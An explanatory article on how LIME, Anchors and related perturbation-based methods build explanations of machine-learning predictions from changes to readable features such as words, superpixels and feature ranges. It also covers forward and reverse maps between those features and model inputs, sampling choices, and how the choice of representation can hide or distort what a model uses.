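# How LIME and Anchors perturb inputs, and why they do it in features people can understand

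## What is a perturbation-based explanation?

A perturbation-based explanation shows why a machine-learning model gave a particular output by changing the input and recording how the output changes. To find out why a classifier rated a film review as positive, one can delete a word, run the classifier again and compare the two scores. A large drop suggests that the rating depended on that word. Each changed copy of the input is a *perturbation*. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and Anchors are two methods that build explanations from many perturbations instead of one. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin developed both.

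*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, defines explaining a prediction as showing someone words or pictures that convey how the parts of an input relate to the model's output. Its first example is a model that predicts flu from a patient's record. The explanation is a short list, with sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare that list with what she knows about flu and decide whether to trust the prediction.

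The list describes the model, though, not the disease. If the patient's ID number were at the top, the doctor would learn that something had gone wrong in training, but nothing about flu. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a real dataset in which the ID number correlated heavily with the class the model was supposed to predict. Accuracy figures don't reveal this fault when the test data contain the same correlation, because the model still scores well.

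### Black-box, post hoc, local, model-agnostic

A *black-box model* is the model being explained, which the explainer uses only by giving it inputs and reading its outputs. The term describes only how someone uses the model, so even a short, readable decision tree counts as a black box as long as nobody looks at its branches. The model is usually written *f*, and for a classifier *f(x)* is typically the probability that the input *x* belongs to some class.

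*Post hoc* means that the explanation comes after training and leaves the model unchanged. The alternative is to build a model that people can read from the start, such as a small set of rules or a linear model with few features. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME and its variants, call this approach ante-hoc and note that such models may predict less well than neural networks. For example, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, a companion paper to LIME, argue that the size of the vocabulary alone rules out an accurate sentiment model made of a few readable rules, even before considering complications such as negation. They also concede that a black box may be unacceptable where law or ethics demands an exact explanation, and that there is little reason to prefer one where a readable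 model is equally accurate.

An explanation is *local* if it covers one prediction and *global* if it covers the model's behaviour as a whole. LIME and Anchors are local methods, which makes their task feasible, because one can explain why a model classifies "This is not bad" as positive without being able to explain everything it does with English sentences. However, two local explanations of the same model can disagree, since a word may affect a flexible model's predictions differently in different sentences. Local explanations can still support broader conclusions when combined. In medical imaging, according to the review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), researchers can pool them across tissue patches, slides or groups of patients.

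A *model-agnostic* method makes no assumption about how a model works internally, so it applies to any model that accepts inputs and returns outputs. Many other post hoc methods need access to the model's internals. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (Zia and Malik, 2026) includes two such groups in its classification, neither of which works on a random forest. Gradient-based methods trace the sensitivity of the output back through the network, and attention-based methods read the weights that a network places on different parts of its input.

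The practical case for model-agnostic explanations is older than LIME. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) pointed out in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* that organisations replace their models, and that users would have to learn to read a new kind of explanation each time if the explanation method depended on the model. Ribeiro and colleagues add that a common format allows comparison. They explained the predictions of two very different sentiment classifiers for the same sentence. One was a logistic regression on single words, and the other was a recurrent neural network (an LSTM) trained on sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent whole sentences. Both explanations were bar charts of words and weights, even though the second model does not use words as features.

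### The procedure in four steps

Most perturbation-based methods follow the same sequence of steps, though their details differ considerably. The running example is the review "This movie is not bad", taken from *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018). The probabilities below are invented.

A perturbation-based explanation describes the input in *interpretable components*, which are units that a person understands, such as a word in a text, a patch of similar neighbouring pixels in an image (a *superpixel*), or a range of values in a table. This description is the input's *interpretable representation*. The review has five words, but to keep the example small, "This movie is" stays fixed throughout, which leaves two components, "not" and "bad".

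A perturbation-based method removes or changes some of the input's components. A *mask* records which ones stay, with a 1 for each component kept and a 0 for each one removed. Two components allow four masks, and *d* components allow 2<sup>*d*</sup>. A text of twenty words therefore has more than a million, and no method can try them all on a long document. LIME and Anchors draw perturbed inputs at random from a *perturbation distribution*, written *D*, which fixes how likely each perturbed input is. As *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) stresses, an explanation based on such a sample is a statistical estimate, and a different sample can give a somewhat different one.

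Removal also needs a definition. We can delete a word from a text, but if we remove part of an image, we have to fill the space with something else. In the running example, removal means deletion.

**Query the model.** Each perturbed input goes through the black-box model, and the explainer records what comes out. For the review there are only four inputs, so the record is complete:

| Mask ("not", "bad") | Text given to the model | Probability of "positive" |
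|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | This movie is not bad | 0.9 |
| (1, 0) | This movie is not | 0.4 |
| (0, 1) | This movie is bad | 0.1 |
| (0, 0) | This movie is | 0.6 |

With a cut-off at 0.5, the model labels the first and last texts positive and the other two negative. The effect of "bad" depends on whether "not" is in the sentence. Deleting "bad" lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.4 when "not" is present, but raises it from 0.1 to 0.6 when "not" is absent. Even in a model this simple, "bad" has no single effect on the prediction, and any summary has to deal with that in some way.

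**Summarise the answers.** This is where the two methods part company.

- LIME returns a weight for each word, positive or negative, which it takes from a simple linear model fitted to the perturbed inputs and the black-box model's outputs on them.
- Anchors returns a rule, called an *anchor*, such as "if 'not' and 'bad' are both present, the model predicts positive", chosen so that the prediction almost always stays the same while the rule holds.

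LIME's weights assign credit to each word separately, so the reader has to infer that two words work together. An Anchors rule names the combination but doesn't show how much each word contributes or what the model does when the rule's conditions aren't met. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical taxonomy of explanation methods, places LIME and Anchors in the same perturbation family but marks several of its formal criteria as inapplicable to Anchors because those criteria require numerical explanations.

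Results on real classifiers show the same contrast. When an LSTM classified the sentence "This is not bad", LIME gave positive weights to both "not" and "bad". Ribeiro and colleagues say this is because only the two words together produce the positive prediction. For the longer sentence containing "movie", also classified by an LSTM, the anchor consisted of the same two words.

Some taxonomies list perturbation methods and surrogate methods as separate families, but LIME belongs to both. It perturbs inputs, and it also fits a *surrogate model*, a simple model that stands in for the complicated one.

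### From single changes to LIME and Anchors

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) connects the logic of perturbation-based explanation to the method of difference, which the philosopher John Stuart Mill described in the nineteenth century. This method compares two cases that are alike except for one circumstance and attributes any difference in the result to that circumstance. The paper shows that 26 explanation methods, including LIME, work by removing features and observing the effect on the model. It defines each method by three choices: how to remove features, which aspect of the model's behaviour to examine, and how to summarise each feature's influence.

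The first general methods for explaining single predictions of any classifier applied Mill's logic literally. Štrumbelj and Kononenko knew of two, both from 2008, one by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko and the other by Lemaire and colleagues. Each varied one feature at a time and took the average change in the prediction as that feature's contribution. This approach fails even on an expression as simple as "1 OR 1", which equals 1. Hiding either value alone leaves the answer at 1, so the method wrongly concludes that neither value matters, even though together they determine the result.

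Štrumbelj and Kononenko addressed this by considering every subset of the features. If both values in the example are unknown and all combinations are equally likely, the expected answer is 3/4, because three of the four combinations give 1. Whichever value is revealed first raises the expected answer to 1, adding 1/4, and the second adds nothing. Averaged over the two possible orders, each value receives 1/8, and together they account for the whole change from 3/4 to 1. This average over all orders is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, and an earlier version of the method from 2009 also retrained the classifier for each subset. The 2010 paper avoided both problems by estimating the average from random samples and using the trained classifier unchanged. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published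 in 2017 and which is now the best-known method related to LIME, also assigns credit using Shapley values.

Computer vision researchers developed a similar experiment, called *occlusion*. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013; conference version 2014), Zeiler and Fergus tested whether an image classifier locates the object or relies on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. With a photograph of a Pomeranian, the probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the classifier's top answer became "tennis ball" if the ball in the picture was still visible.

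Zeiler and Fergus also looked inside the network and found that the strongest feature sometimes responded to a different part of the image from the one that most affected the output. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in one of the upper layers responded to the lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. This is a modest argument for measuring outputs directly. However, like the 2008 methods, occlusion with a square that covers one region at a time can miss the importance of two regions when either is enough to support the classification.

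LIME, introduced in 2016, removes many components at once in random combinations, then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to the perturbations closest to the original. It also clearly separates the features a model computes with from the components in which a person reads the explanation. Choosing these components comes before the three choices in Covert and colleagues' scheme, which takes the features as given. Knab and colleagues counted 21,343 papers citing LIME as of January 2025, and Zia and Malik still describe LIME and SHAP as the two most widely adopted post hoc methods.

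*Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a workshop paper from November 2016 by the same three researchers, described a fault in linear explanations. A list of weights may be accurate near one input, but the reader can't tell how far from that input it stays accurate. The paper proposed a variant called aLIME, or anchor LIME, which looks for the shortest if-then rule that keeps the prediction nearly constant. In one example, a model used census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The rule for one person was that they had no education beyond high school, so a reader can tell which other people it applies to.

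The full version, Anchors, followed in 2018 with a new search procedure and a preference for rules that apply to as many inputs as possible. Ribeiro and colleagues use an example to show why it is needed. A reader who sees that "not" has a positive weight in "This movie is not bad" may expect the word to have a positive effect in a review that calls a film "not good", where its effect is negative. The anchor for the first sentence requires both "not" and "bad", so it doesn't suggest that "not" is positive on its own.

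## Why make the changes in features that people can understand?

A text classifier usually computes with word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that stand for words, and an image classifier with the red, green and blue values of every pixel. In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues require an explanation to use a representation that people understand, whatever features the model uses. The original input *x* is a list of *d* numbers, and its interpretable representation *x′* is a list of *d′* ones and zeros, with one entry for each word or superpixel. For an image, *d′* is far smaller than *d*.

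That requirement applies to the explanation the reader sees. In the Anchors paper, Ribeiro and colleagues require the perturbations to use a representation that makes sense to humans too. They credit this stronger requirement to the LIME paper, which states it only for explanations, although its method does sample perturbed inputs by masking words and superpixels. A method could meet the first requirement without the second by changing a model's raw inputs and then translating the results into readable terms. In *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, Sokol and Flach (2020) consider this practical for tables, but not for images or text.

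*Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, an O'Reilly article by LIME's inventors, presents changes that people can understand almost as a by-product. Anyone who can't look inside a model has to change its input to learn how it behaves, and can choose to change parts that make sense to people. There are better reasons than convenience, but some of them support only the weaker requirement.

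### What readable components gain

If an explanation of a film review gave dimension 212 of an embedding a weight of 0.3, the reader couldn't use it, because the dimension has no name and she couldn't check it against anything in the review. Ribeiro and colleagues add in their companion paper that a simpler model doesn't help, because even a readable type of model is unreadable when it is trained on unreadable features. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) reached the same conclusion in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, after building prediction tools for users including social workers, doctors and security analysts.

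This is a strong argument for explaining in words, but it applies only to the explanation the reader sees. A method could satisfy it by altering the numbers in the embeddings, adding up the effects for each word and presenting a list of words.

Changing an input in readable units makes it possible to test the features people ask about. Someone who wonders why a classifier labelled a photo "beagle" wants to know whether the ears or the grass mattered. Changing one pixel tests neither, because neighbouring pixels are so alike that the ear is still visible. In a text, random changes to single characters would mostly test how the model handles misspellings. Sokol and Flach call sampling from raw pixels or raw text semantically ill-defined. Pixel changes are a poor way to answer people's questions, but image classifiers can still react strongly to changes that no person notices.

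Readable components often require less computation too, because there are fewer of them. An image divided into 10 superpixels has 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 masks, and a computer could try them all. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If a mask could keep or remove each number separately, there would be 2<sup>150,528</sup> masks, a number with more than 45,000 digits.

The comparison exaggerates the saving, since LIME and Anchors try only a sample of the masks. It's fairer to compare how many model queries it takes to fit a linear surrogate model. Ordinary least squares needs at least as many perturbed inputs as weights to determine all the weights, so it takes at least 10 queries for the superpixels and over 150,000 for the pixel values. Methods that assume most weights are zero can need fewer. The queries can be slow even with superpixels. Ribeiro and colleagues needed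 under three seconds on a laptop to explain a random forest's prediction using 5,000 perturbed inputs, but about ten minutes to explain one prediction of the image classifier Inception using superpixels.

But this is an argument for using few components, which aren't necessarily readable. Principal component analysis is a statistical technique that compresses many columns of data into a few mixtures of them, and Zytek and colleagues give its output as an example of unreadable features. A long document has the opposite problem, because its components are all readable but there are thousands of them.

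The choice of components determines which question an explanation answers, as Sokol and Flach point out. In the Anchors paper, Ribeiro and colleagues examined a system that answers questions about a picture. They used the words of the question as components and left the picture unchanged. When asked "What animal is featured in this picture?", the system answered "dog", and the anchor was the single word "What". The system also answered "dog" when asked about the floor. If they had used patches of the picture as components, the explanation would have been about the picture and would not have revealed this flaw in how the system handles questions.

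When the features are words or image patches, every query to the model is an experiment the reader could have proposed herself, such as removing a word to see what happens. Changing unreadable components also tests something specific, but she can't tell what. This is the best reason to require that the changes themselves be made in features people can understand.

### Readable to whom?

People differ in which components they find clear and useful. According to the LIME paper, machine-learning practitioners may be able to read a small Bayesian network (a diagram of probabilistic dependencies), while laypeople may be more comfortable with a few weighted features. People also differ in how many rules they are willing to work through. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a 2014 paper by Alex Freitas that mentions one case in which 41 rules were overwhelming and another in which a user patiently analysed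 29,050. Under the definition in *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019), a good interpretation must be relevant to its human audience as well as accurate.

Zytek and colleagues tried to pin down what makes a feature interpretable. They reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features and found that only 30 offered even a brief definition or measure, and that just one had measured interpretability directly in a user study. Their own taxonomy separates *model-ready* features, which are in the final form that the model expects, from features that help people make decisions in the real world. Four properties characterise the second group:

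- A *readable* feature uses a vocabulary that its users know. "x12" fails, and so does "M_miss_DOB" for a mother's missing date of birth.
- A *human-worded* feature has the phrasing most natural to its users, such as "gender: male" instead of "gender is male: true".
- An *understandable* feature refers to a real-world quantity that users can reason about. Age qualifies, but the logarithm of humidity may not.
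- A *meaningful* feature is one that users have reason to think is related to the outcome.

They illustrate the properties with an imaginary model that predicts a car's maximum speed from normalised data, meaning numbers rescaled to a common range:

| Feature | Readable | Human-worded | Understandable | Meaningful | Model-ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horsepower | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
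| Normalised horsepower | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Colour | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| "Colour is blue" (true or false) | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| x12 | no | no | no | no | yes |

In the full example, only a composite score called "quality" has all four properties and is also ready for the model, so someone has to translate the other features.

Their projects with real users show how much wording can matter. In one, social workers used a model that scored each case's risk from 1 to 20 to help them decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. The model was a linear regression on more than 400 features, which people had selected by hand and described in ordinary language, so it was fully interpretable by the usual definitions. Yet the features caused most of the confusion and distrust. The social workers struggled with phrases such as "role of child is sibling is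 FALSE", but they often referred to age categories based on child development, such as infant, toddler and teenager.

Security analysts wanted features that were less processed than the ones their model used. The model used summary figures, such as the number of failed requests for internet addresses, to detect infected computers. The analysts found the relevant lines of the original log more useful than these figures, because they had to investigate the particular addresses a machine had contacted.

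Requiring an explanation's features to be meaningful is risky, though. In the child-welfare project, the explanation for one case showed that missing dates of birth for two parents lowered the predicted risk considerably, and an expert objected that she couldn't imagine this being protective. If the developers had limited the explanation to features that seemed meaningful, she would not have seen this one, and a possible fault in the model would have stayed hidden. The same limit would hide a model's use of a patient ID number to predict a disease. An explanation used to check a model should have readable and understandable components, but it should keep the implausible ones.

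### What the chosen components cannot express

Some model behaviour can't be described in terms of the components an explainer uses. The LIME paper gives the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned images as "retro", which the presence or absence of superpixels can't explain. The sepia tone covers the whole photograph, so if LIME turns one patch grey, the others are still sepia, and no mask changes the tone while leaving the objects in place. LIME may give each patch a little credit for the colour they all share. A reader who sees a highlighted patch with an old car in it could easily conclude that the car made the image look retro.

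Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how faithful an explanation is by comparing the surrogate model's outputs with the black-box model's on the perturbed inputs. This can detect a linear surrogate that is too simple, but it might well miss the sepia problem, because the surrogate could predict the effect of greying out patches almost perfectly without "sepia" appearing in the explanation.

Text has a similar gap. A representation that records only which words are present discards their order, so an explanation built on it can't show that a model treats "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" differently. Sokol and Flach suggest adding *n*-grams, short runs of neighbouring words, as components. Similarly, when Ribeiro and colleagues explained a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, they included the labels of neighbouring words in the interpretable representation. One resulting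 anchor was that the program labels "play" as a noun when a determiner such as "a" comes before it, a rule that individual words alone couldn't express as generally.

A component for colour tone would solve the sepia case in the same way, with 1 for the original tones and 0 for neutral ones. But someone has to suspect that tone matters before adding the component. Each addition also makes the explanation longer and the space of masks larger, so the explainer can't include everything. No setting of LIME or Anchors removes this trade-off between readability and expressive power.

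### Do tables need a separate representation?

The columns of a table already have names, such as age or income, and people can often understand these features as they are. For this reason, Sokol and Flach say that tabular data, unlike pixels and word embeddings, don't need an interpretable representation to be explainable, though a particular question may still call for one. Suppose a product contains 70 grams of sugar per 100 grams. If the component is "exactly 70 grams", then 0 grams and 100 grams both count as its absence, which is rarely the distinction people want. "High sugar content" is closer to how people think, and it requires a range.

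Grouping values into ranges loses information. Suppose a feature has the value 6.5 and the ranges are below 5, from 5 up to 7, and 7 or above. The usual mask records a 1 if a perturbed value is in the same range as the original and a 0 otherwise, so values below 5 and values of 7 or above both become 0. The mask therefore can't distinguish between them, even if the model approves applicants in one of those ranges and rejects them in the other.

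How someone represents a column also affects its apparent importance. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, explained a model's prediction of whether one person in a US census dataset had an income above $50,000. With age as a plain number, SHAP ranked it as the most important feature, with a weight of 0.99. They then divided age into 12 ranges of equal width and replaced each person's age with the median for their range. The weight fell to 0.37 and age dropped to fifth place, although the model was the same.

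In other experiments, the rank of age shifted by as much as 20 places, but the researchers retrained the model for each version of the feature, so the shift partly reflects changes in the model itself. They tested only SHAP, and the effect may be larger or smaller for LIME and Anchors. Still, the single-person example is enough to show that using an ordinary column is not a neutral choice.

### When readable features hide what the model uses

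The same freedom lets developers deceive people. Zytek and colleagues imagine a model that raises a person's predicted risk of reoffending if the person is black. A developer could fold race into a broad component called "socioeconomic factors", which sounds reasonable but hides the effect of race. More generally, they warn that using anything other than the model-ready features risks making an explanation less faithful to the model.

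Hwang and colleagues showed that a much simpler step can hide the importance of race. On census data about public health insurance, merging White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race in the explanations close to zero. About 98% of the explanations still added up to the model's original prediction, so checking for that would not have revealed the problem. They advise auditors to examine how the developer prepared the data as well as the model itself. An auditor who can query the model might also repeat the explanation with race as a separate component.

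Audits of that kind help when a named feature is hidden inside another, but image classifiers also use patterns that people can't see and have no name for. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, using small photographs in ten classes. They picked a new class for each training image and altered the image very slightly, until an existing classifier assigned it to that class. A photograph of a dog might now be labelled "cat", though a person would still see a dog. The researchers trained a new classifier on the altered images with the new labels, and it achieved good accuracy on ordinary test images with correct labels. The visible content of the training images could not have taught it this, so the invisible patterns must carry real information about the classes.

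LIME's measurement can therefore be correct and still mislead. When LIME greys out a dog's ears, it also removes any patterns in that patch that people can't see. If the model's output drops, the reader will attribute the drop to the ears, even if the patterns caused it. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model unless the training changes too. One option is *adversarial training*, in which the model learns from images altered to mislead it as much as possible, so that it relies less on patterns that a tiny change can reverse.

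According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), adversarial training often makes image features more interpretable, but in other kinds of data the robust features don't match patterns people perceive the way they do in images, and the training can even reduce the fidelity of explanations.

Another response is to extend what people can understand. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining new words for machine concepts, on the premise that humans and machines divide the world into different concepts. They grant that a longer description in ordinary language may exist for any concept, but argue that it would be too cumbersome to reuse and combine with others.

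Their best evidence that people can learn such concepts comes from chess. In 2023, Schut and colleagues extracted unfamiliar ideas from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. Most readers of explanations lack a grandmaster's expertise or the time to study. Even if people had a word for a new concept, LIME and Anchors could not use the concept without a way to remove it from an input.

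## How can the interpretable features be a transformation of the model's inputs?

To remove a component from an input, an explainer must convert the changed description into a form the model can process. Two functions connect the interpretable feature space with the model's own inputs. The *forward map*, *h*, converts an original input *x* to its interpretable representation, *x′* = *h*(*x*). The *reverse map*, *r*, converts a mask *z′* to a model input, *z* = *r*(*z′*).

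The reverse map is necessary because the black-box model can't take a mask as input. A sentiment classifier takes text, so the mask (1, 0) must first be converted to "This movie is not". In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues draw a mask, recover the matching input *z* in the original representation, and compute the black-box model's output, *f*(*z*). They then train the surrogate model on only the masks and the corresponding outputs.

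LIME's weights therefore describe the combined function *f*(*r*(*z′*)) rather than *f* alone. Two people who explain the same prediction with the same components but different reverse maps can get different weights.

### Maps that lose nothing

For a single text or picture, the reverse map is simple. According to Sokol and Flach, it only has to store the order of the words, or the position and original pixels of each superpixel. If the replacement content is also fixed, such as black for every removed patch, each mask gives exactly one input. For example, the *Lime* class in Captum, a library of explanation methods for the neural-network framework PyTorch, replaces removed values with a baseline, which is zero unless the user supplies another.

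*bLIMEy* ("build LIME yourself"; Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) presents a framework for building LIME-like explainers from interchangeable parts. Sokol and colleagues want the forward map to be one-to-one, with a unique inverse, because any other map adds randomness unrelated to the model. In their view, words and superpixels meet this condition.

The interpretable features are a transformation of the model's inputs only among the perturbed copies of one input, and even there with small exceptions. For example, if every occurrence of a word is a separate component, deleting the first "very" from "very very good" gives the same text as deleting the second, so two masks produce the same input. This does no harm, because LIME only needs each mask to produce a single input.

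An interpretable representation can also be an ordinary number. Suppose a credit model reads income in this form:

*u* = (log<sub>10</sub>(income) − 4.5) / 0.5

An income of $100,000 becomes (5 − 4.5) / 0.5 = 1.0, and $30,000 becomes about −0.05. A loan officer can't easily interpret −0.05, but the calculation has an exact inverse, income = 10<sup>0.5*u* + 4.5</sup>, so every value of *u* corresponds to one amount in dollars. The developers have already written the code that converts dollars to *u*, because they use it to prepare incomes for the model. An explainer can vary the income in dollars, run each new amount through that code, and query the model.

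This conversion loses no information, but the choice of space affects which perturbed inputs count as close. A change of $10,000 in either direction moves the richer applicant from 1.0 to 0.91 or 1.08. It moves the poorer one from −0.05 to −0.40 or 0.20, a much larger change in the model's input. Random changes of a fixed size in *u* would instead change every income by the same percentage.

In *Transformation Importance with Applications to Cosmology*, Singh, Ha and colleagues (2020) turn this idea into a general method called TRIM. If a transformation *T* has an inverse, one can explain the function *f′*(*s*) = *f*(*T*<sup>−1</sup>(*s*)) in place of *f*, without retraining the model. They say that any local explanation method can be used to explain *f′*, and name LIME as an example. Their own experiments mostly used contextual decomposition, which needs access to a neural network's internals.

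Their main transformation is the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine. A mask can then keep one band of frequencies and remove the rest. They applied this method to a network that uses maps of mass across the sky to estimate how much matter the universe contains. The network was trained on 100,000 simulated maps, so the researchers wanted to know whether it relied on physics or on quirks of the simulation. The importance of the frequencies peaked at a scale that seems to correspond to galaxy clusters and declined at finer scales, where the simulations lose detail.

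A physically plausible explanation can still be wrong about the model, so Singh and colleagues also ran a test with a known answer, on simulated data in which one randomly chosen frequency determined the class. Over 500 datasets, contextual decomposition failed to rank that frequency first in 0.4% of cases, compared with 4.0% for SHAP. They did not test LIME.

Frequencies can also reveal behaviour that superpixels hide. *Human-interpretable model explainability on high-dimensional data* (de Mijolla, Frye and colleagues, 2020) compares an ordinary image classifier with one trained to resist adversarial changes. A barely visible change to an image switched the ordinary classifier's prediction from "horse" to "ship" but left the robust classifier's prediction the same. Shapley values for the frequencies showed that the ordinary classifier was sensitive to very fine detail, while the robust one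 relied on coarse structure.

Superpixels would not show this difference, just as they don't show Ilyas and colleagues' invisible patterns. Frequencies would show the difference, but not where in the picture the detail is.

### When one mask stands for many inputs

The map from ages to age bands has no exact inverse. Suppose an applicant is 33 and the component is "aged 29 to 37". The forward map turns every age in the band into 1 and every other age into 0. In the other direction, a 1 fits nine different whole ages, and the reverse map has to return only one of them.

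Suppose also that the model gives a score of 0.2 to people aged up to 30 and 0.8 to anyone older. If the reverse map draws uniformly from the nine ages, two of them give 0.2 and seven give 0.8. The same mask therefore has two possible scores, with a mean of

(2 × 0.2 + 7 × 0.8) / 9 ≈ 0.67,

which is a score that the model never gives to anyone. The applicant's own score is 0.8, but reversing the applicant's mask may produce a 29-year-old who scores 0.2.

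Averaging 100 draws reduces the typical error in the estimated mean from about 0.25 to about 0.025, but takes 100 queries. Averaging more draws cannot recover the jump at age 30. The mean also depends on the distribution the reverse map draws from. If that distribution matched a population in which half of the people in the band were 29 or 30, the mean would be 0.5.

For numerical columns, LIME draws values from a normal distribution fitted to the data in the band and cut off at the band's edges. Sokol and colleagues identify this step as a source of the randomness that earlier researchers had observed in LIME's explanations without finding its cause. Sokol and Flach explain that a 0 in the mask adds another random step, because the reverse map must choose one of the other bands before choosing a value within it.

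The sampled values must also be consistent with each other. LIME draws a person's age band as a single category and only then converts it to ones and zeros. If it stored each band as a separate yes-or-no column and changed the columns independently, it could put one person in two age bands.

### Sampling first and translating afterwards

For tables, Sokol and colleagues propose reversing the order. The explainer draws complete rows in the original feature space, queries the model on them, and then applies the forward map to obtain the masks. In the age example, three draws might look like this:

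| Age drawn | Model's score | Mask for "29 to 37" |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 29 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 45 | 0.8 | 0 |

This approach never has to turn a mask into an input, so it needs no reverse map. The explanation must use interpretable features because a person has to read it, but the sampling doesn't have to. If a table's columns are already readable, a person can still understand every perturbation, which isn't true of random changes to pixels.

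Captum supports both orders in a more general class, LimeBase, which requires a reverse map to sample in the interpretable space or a forward map to sample in the original space. The function that weights the samples receives the perturbed input in both forms, so the user can measure closeness in either space.

Sokol and Flach expect sampling in the original space to make explanations more stable. The benefit may be modest, since the draws are still random, and Sokol and colleagues acknowledge that only a fixed random seed guarantees the same explanation twice. A 29-year-old and a 33-year-old also still share a mask despite their different scores. The main improvement is that nobody has to invent a person to match a mask, so we can choose the distribution of perturbed inputs, which the reverse map used to determine.

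However, the explainer now has to keep the sample local. When LIME deletes words from a review, every perturbed text contains only words from that review, so the sample stays close to it. Rows drawn in the original space could come from anywhere in the data.

In the age example, the explanation can depend heavily on which ages are sampled from outside the band. With one yes-or-no component and equal weights for all samples, the linear surrogate's weight is the mean score inside the band minus the mean score outside it. That weight is 0.67 − 0.2 = +0.47 if all the people drawn from outside the band are younger than 29, but 0.67 − 0.8 = −0.13 if they are all older than 37. Being aged 29 to 37 therefore counts in the applicant's favour in one explanation and against the applicant in the other, even though the model and the band are the same. Sampling from masks doesn't fully avoid this problem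 either, because it has to choose another band for every 0.

A proximity kernel helps by giving distant rows less weight, but Sokol and colleagues also recommend a sampler designed to stay near the original input. One example is Growing Spheres, which searches outwards from that input until the model's prediction changes. This matters because a surrogate has nothing to learn from a sample in which the model's output barely varies.

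To illustrate this, they drew 150 points around one flower in the Iris dataset using several samplers. Some samplers had trouble reaching the nearest change of class when it was far from the flower. They used only one small dataset, so the results don't rank the samplers in general. Knab and colleagues describe many LIME variants that replace the standard random sampling, including one with a sampling distribution designed to be both local and unbiased.

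Sampling in the original space also removes the need to choose bands in advance. Sokol and colleagues fitted a small decision tree to samples from a model with a curved boundary between two classes. The tree's cut-off values came from the samples, and it followed the boundary better than a linear surrogate did. In the age example, a tree could place its cut at 30. With a tree, the reader would get a set of conditions instead of a weight for each feature.

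### Translating the finished explanation

One can also let the explanation method work in whatever space suits it and translate the result. Zytek, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Pyreal*, built a software system for tabular data that does this. It distinguishes four feature spaces, which they illustrate with the location of a block of houses in California:

| Feature space | Who or what it serves | Location |
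|---|---|---|
| Original | The data as they arrive | latitude 37.7, longitude −122.5 |
| Model-ready | The model | "neighbourhood is Oceanview" = true |
| Algorithm-ready | The explanation method | neighbourhood = Oceanview |
| Interpretable | The reader | Oceanview (San Francisco) |

The algorithm-ready space exists because of perturbation. The model in this example has a separate true-or-false column for every neighbourhood. If an explanation method changed those columns one at a time, it could put a block of houses in two neighbourhoods or in none. Changing a single neighbourhood category instead avoids these impossible rows.

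Pyreal's method of translating an explanation depends on how the data was transformed. When feature contributions add up, as in SHAP, Pyreal can sum the contributions of all the neighbourhood columns to get one figure for location. A rescaled column keeps the same contribution, and a column that the developers left out of the model gets zero. Pyreal stops translating when it reaches a step it can't undo. For example, if the developers merged several columns into a total before training, there may be no way to divide the total's contribution among them.

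The Pyreal team showed 94 people explanations of house-price and student-performance predictions, some in model-ready features and some in interpretable ones. Participants rated their usefulness from 1 to 5:

| Participants | Interpretable features | Model-ready features |
|---|---|---|
| Little data expertise, no real-estate experience | 3.06 | 2.40 |
| More data expertise, no real-estate experience | 2.73 | 3.01 |
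| Real-estate experience (house prices only) | 2.88 | 2.72 |

The translation helped the people it was meant for. One participant had asked about a model-ready explanation, "what does -0.58 bedrooms mean?" But people with more data expertise gave the translated versions lower ratings, and even the highest average rating was only about the middle of the scale. The ratings measure how useful people found the explanations, which may differ from how well they understood the model.

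### Approximate reverse maps

Some readable descriptions discard so much detail that the input can only be partly rebuilt from them. Singh and colleagues explained a fake-news classifier that takes word counts as input. They grouped the words into topics, sets of words that tend to occur together. The topic that contributed most to the label "fake" included "clinton" and "emails". A few topics are easier to read than thousands of word counts, but an article's mix of topics doesn't determine how often each word appears in it.

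TRIM can deal with this by keeping the part of the input that the reverse map does not rebuild. *Adaptive wavelet distillation from neural networks through interpretations* (2021) gives the formula. In the notation above, the leftover part is *e* = *x* − *r*(*h*(*x*)), and the function to explain is *f*(*r*(*w*) + *e*), where *w* is the readable description. If "emails" occurs five times in an article and the topics alone rebuild 3.2 occurrences, the other 1.8 go into *e*.

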